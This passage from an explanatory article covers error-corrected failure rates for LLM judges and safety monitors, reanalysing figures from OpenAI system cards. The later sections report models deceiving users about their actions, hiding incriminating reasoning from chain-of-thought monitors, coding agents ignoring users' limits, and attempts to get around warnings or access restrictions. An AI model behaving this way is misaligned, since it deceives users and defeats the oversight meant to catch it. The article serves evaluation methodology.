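5. Report sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
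7. Weaken the claim when these figures look bad.

Items 1 and 4 require more than most evaluations provide, and items 5 to 7 require even more. Under item 7, evaluators shouldn't try several corrections and keep the most favourable result if J is low. Fiedler cites a benchmark on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%, so poor judges are not rare. The table adds the judge's prompt, the threshold and how the evaluator sampled the outputs, which the checklist omits.

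Many evaluations report how often the judge agrees with people instead of its error rates. High agreement alone does not justify running statistical tests on raw judge scores, though researchers often cite it as a reason to do so. In simulations with numeric scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant. The paper also notes that evaluation tools rarely separate the labels used to improve a judge from those used to test it. Evaluators should report whether they kept the two sets apart.

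OpenAI had people check claims that its automated hallucination grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than people did. But the grader marked only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong. If people had disagreed with it on a quarter of those claims, they would have had to mark at least 20.5% of them as wrong, which is hard to reconcile with people finding fewer errors than the grader. The people probably checked a set of claims with many more errors, in which case the 75% doesn't show how often the grader is wrong on ordinary traffic.

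### A model report for the running example

In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the judge flagged 214 of 10,500 outputs and reviewers labelled a random 500 of them. A complete report could be this short, with the source of the prompts and the review procedure made up for illustration:

> We estimate that 6.5% of the model's replies to prompts like those in our March traffic are failures under the attached guidelines (95% interval 4.6% to 8.4%), based on one reply to each of 10,500 randomly drawn prompts. The judge scored every reply, and we flagged the 214 (2.0%) that scored at least 0.5. We fixed the judge's version and prompt, both attached, before labelling. Reviewers who couldn't see the scores then labelled 500 replies chosen at random. We had flagged 13 of the 36 they labelled as failures and 1 of the 464 they labelled as non-failures. We used these labels to correct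 the flagged share with PPI++. The interval accounts for the random choice of prompts and of replies to label, but not for variation between judge runs or mistakes by reviewers.

A reader can use the counts to check the result, which would be impossible if the report gave only the corrected rate and its interval. The labels alone give a failure rate of 7.2%, with an interval from 4.9% to 9.5%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 5.1%. The judge's sensitivity is 36%, but with only 36 labelled failures its 95% Wilson interval runs from 22% to 52%. That interval is too wide for a reader to reuse the judge's error rates on another model.

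A report that compares two models should give the same counts for each model and a paired interval for the difference.

### Converting precision and recall into a failure rate

Developers often describe a judge by its precision and recall. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are failures. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision gives the share of outputs that are correctly flagged failures. Dividing by the recall then adds the failures that the judge missed:

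failure rate = flagged share × precision / recall.

In the running example, the judge flags 2% of outputs at a threshold of 0.5, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30. The failure rate is therefore 0.02 × 0.90 / 0.30, or 6%.

The formula is exact when all three numbers describe the same outputs. Precision often differs on other outputs because it depends on how common failures are. The same judge flags 0.66% of outputs from the earlier model that fails 1.5% of the time, and only 68% of those flags are correct. Using the old precision of 90% would give a failure rate of 2.0%.

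### Deception in GPT-5's traffic

OpenAI uses "deception" for replies that misrepresent a model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. OpenAI measured how often this happens by running an automated monitor on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before replying, in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

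OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. The conversion gives 4.8% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 4.6% for o3 and 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. The corrected rates are almost the same as the flagged shares because the monitor has about as many false alarms as misses.

That conclusion holds only if the precision and recall also apply to the production traffic, and the card doesn't establish this. It gives neither the size of the dataset nor the share of its conversations that were deceptive. If that share was π, the monitor's false-alarm rate on the dataset was

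false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × π / (1 − π).

If half the dataset was deceptive, the false-alarm rate comes to 19.7%. A monitor with that rate would flag at least about a fifth of ordinary traffic, but this one flagged 2.1% of one model's responses. So either deceptive conversations were a small minority of the dataset, or the monitor raised far fewer false alarms on real traffic than on the dataset.

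The next table assumes that the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate were the same in both places and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula.

| Deceptive share of the dataset | False-alarm rate | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 15% | 3.5% | impossible | 1.6% |

The published figures are therefore consistent with a rate for gpt-5-thinking anywhere from near zero to about 2.5%, which would be the rate if the monitor raised no false alarms. The rate could be even higher if the monitor's recall is lower on real traffic than on the dataset.

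The difference between the models is better supported than either rate. In the first three rows it stays between 3.2 and 3.3 percentage points, because equal false-alarm rates cancel in the subtraction. But this assumes that the monitor works equally well on both models, and OpenAI gives only one precision and one recall. If gpt-5-thinking revealed less in its chain of thought, the monitor would flag it less often even if its behaviour were no better. In a section added in April 2026, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's chains of thought were easier to monitor than o3's on average across a set of tests. This makes that explanation for the difference less likely, although the tests used other tasks.

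The card also has no interval for the flagged shares and no count of conversations. The single rate combines minor and more serious kinds of deception, though a chart breaks it down by category.

Measuring precision on the traffic itself would require fairly little reviewing. Reviewing 200 flagged responses would be enough to estimate a precision of 81% with a standard error of about 3 points. Measuring recall requires much more reviewing, because missed deceptive responses are rare. If 2% of responses are deceptive and the monitor misses 16% of those, 1,000 unflagged responses contain only about three deceptive ones. This may be why developers measure recall on a dataset assembled for the purpose, but they should then describe how they assembled it.

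### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published some much lower rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show possible signs of three kinds of distress or dependence:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
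| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates describe what the conversations contain, not how often the model replied badly. The two columns also use different definitions in the second row. The user figure counts explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that small measurement differences can significantly change such low rates and that its estimates may change materially. In a footnote, it explains that detecting enough of the real cases means accepting some false positives. But it publishes no precision or recall for the detector, so readers can't work out the true rates from the figures. It is also unclear whether the figures are raw flagged shares or have already been corrected.

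If 0.15% is a raw share, the true rate would be 0.09% with a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, and 0.34% with a precision of 90% and a recall of 40%. The post reports 71% to 77% agreement between clinicians on whether the model's responses were desirable, but this doesn't measure how well the detector finds signs of distress.

False alarms can distort a failure rate more when it counts users instead of messages. Suppose the system marks a user whenever it flags any of their messages, and it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Among people who send 100 messages a week, it would wrongly mark about 0.1% each week, which is two thirds of the published 0.15%. To rule this out, a reader would need to know how the system combines messages and how many messages users send.

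The post also reports how much an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses, and for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms it gives three figures:

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Fall in undesirable responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent production traffic | the August version of GPT-5 | 65% |
| Difficult test conversations, graded automatically | the previous GPT-5 | 73% to 8% of responses, a fall of 89% |
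| Difficult conversations, graded by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% |

Each figure comes from a different combination of conversations, judge and earlier model, so they aren't three estimates of the same improvement. For average production traffic, the post gives only the relative reduction, so the share of responses that still fall short is unknown. Readers can't estimate that share from the test figures, because OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates on these tests are not representative of such traffic.

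### Rates from simulated traffic in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing estimates of how a new model would behave on ordinary traffic before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method. OpenAI takes real conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off at some point, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated system then labels the replies. This avoids the problem with deliberately hard tests, whose error rates don't apply to everyday use.

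OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of that model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, a failure rate of 0.0466%. Four decimal places suggest much more precision than the method can provide. Even with a perfect labeller, OpenAI would need about 466 million independent outputs to reduce the standard error to 0.0001 percentage points. With a million outputs, the standard error would be about 0.002 percentage points.

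Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave an estimate of about 0.056% of conversation turns for the next model. The two estimates don't establish that harassment rose by a fifth, because the prompts changed along with the model. The first estimate used conversations from GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic, and the second used conversations from GPT-5.4 Thinking's. The wording also changed. The earlier figure refers to violations, while the 0.056% refers to flags, as the share of turns that "would be marked as potentially violating" the policy.

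OpenAI checked the simulation by having GPT-5.4 Thinking re-answer conversations from its own traffic, then comparing the rates with those for its real replies. The rates differed, and OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. This check is useful, but it can't reveal mistakes that the automatic labeller makes equally on real and simulated replies. If the labeller missed half the harassment in both, the rates could match and still be half the true value. The discussion of these estimates doesn't report the labeller's precision or recall, so a reader can't convert 0.056% into a failure rate.

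The missing figures matter less for OpenAI's stated purpose in the GPT-5.4 card, which is mainly to look for worrying regressions. A labeller with stable error rates can detect a large increase in the failure rate without measuring the rate itself accurately.

The GPT-5.5 card has more validation for a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour in coding agents, such as ignoring a user's limits on what the agent may change. The monitor grades behaviour from 0 to 4, and it graded 0.01% of simulated turns as 3 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Because these figures are rounded, each could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, so one model's rate could be nearly three times the other's.

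OpenAI reports a recall of 97.6% for this monitor on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, with ten gradings of each. Because those 210 gradings cover only 21 different transcripts, the monitor's recall on similar transcripts could be as low as 87% even if it had caught all 21. On another 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline, it gave a grade of 3 or higher only 69% of the time.

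The card also doesn't explain how staff found the 21 transcripts, which could affect the measured recall. OpenAI says its reviewers mainly read transcripts already graded 3 or 4. If the 21 came from that process, the monitor had already caught them once, and the measured recall would be too high. A separate test supports this concern. When OpenAI removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's prompt, the monitor gave fewer than half of the severity 3 cases a grade of 3, though it still gave 95% of them at least a 2. The text gives no precision, so this rate can't be converted either.

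OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger simulation, with more than 54,000 internal tasks for the coding agent Codex. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags of severity 3 or above than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A relative drop like this is more convincing when the counts behind it are larger. A fall from 17 flags to 8 is also 53% and could easily be chance, while a fall from 170 to 80 almost certainly isn't.

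The monitor's recall may also have differed between the two models. OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and it reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If recall was 90% for Sol and 60% for Astra, with equal precision, the true drop would be about 30%. For the difference in recall to explain the entire reported drop, recall would have to be less than half as high for Astra as for Sol.

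OpenAI says its evidence of reduced monitorability comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra also did better in a separate evaluation, trying to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. A real improvement is therefore the more likely explanation, but measuring its size would require knowing the monitor's precision and recall for each model.
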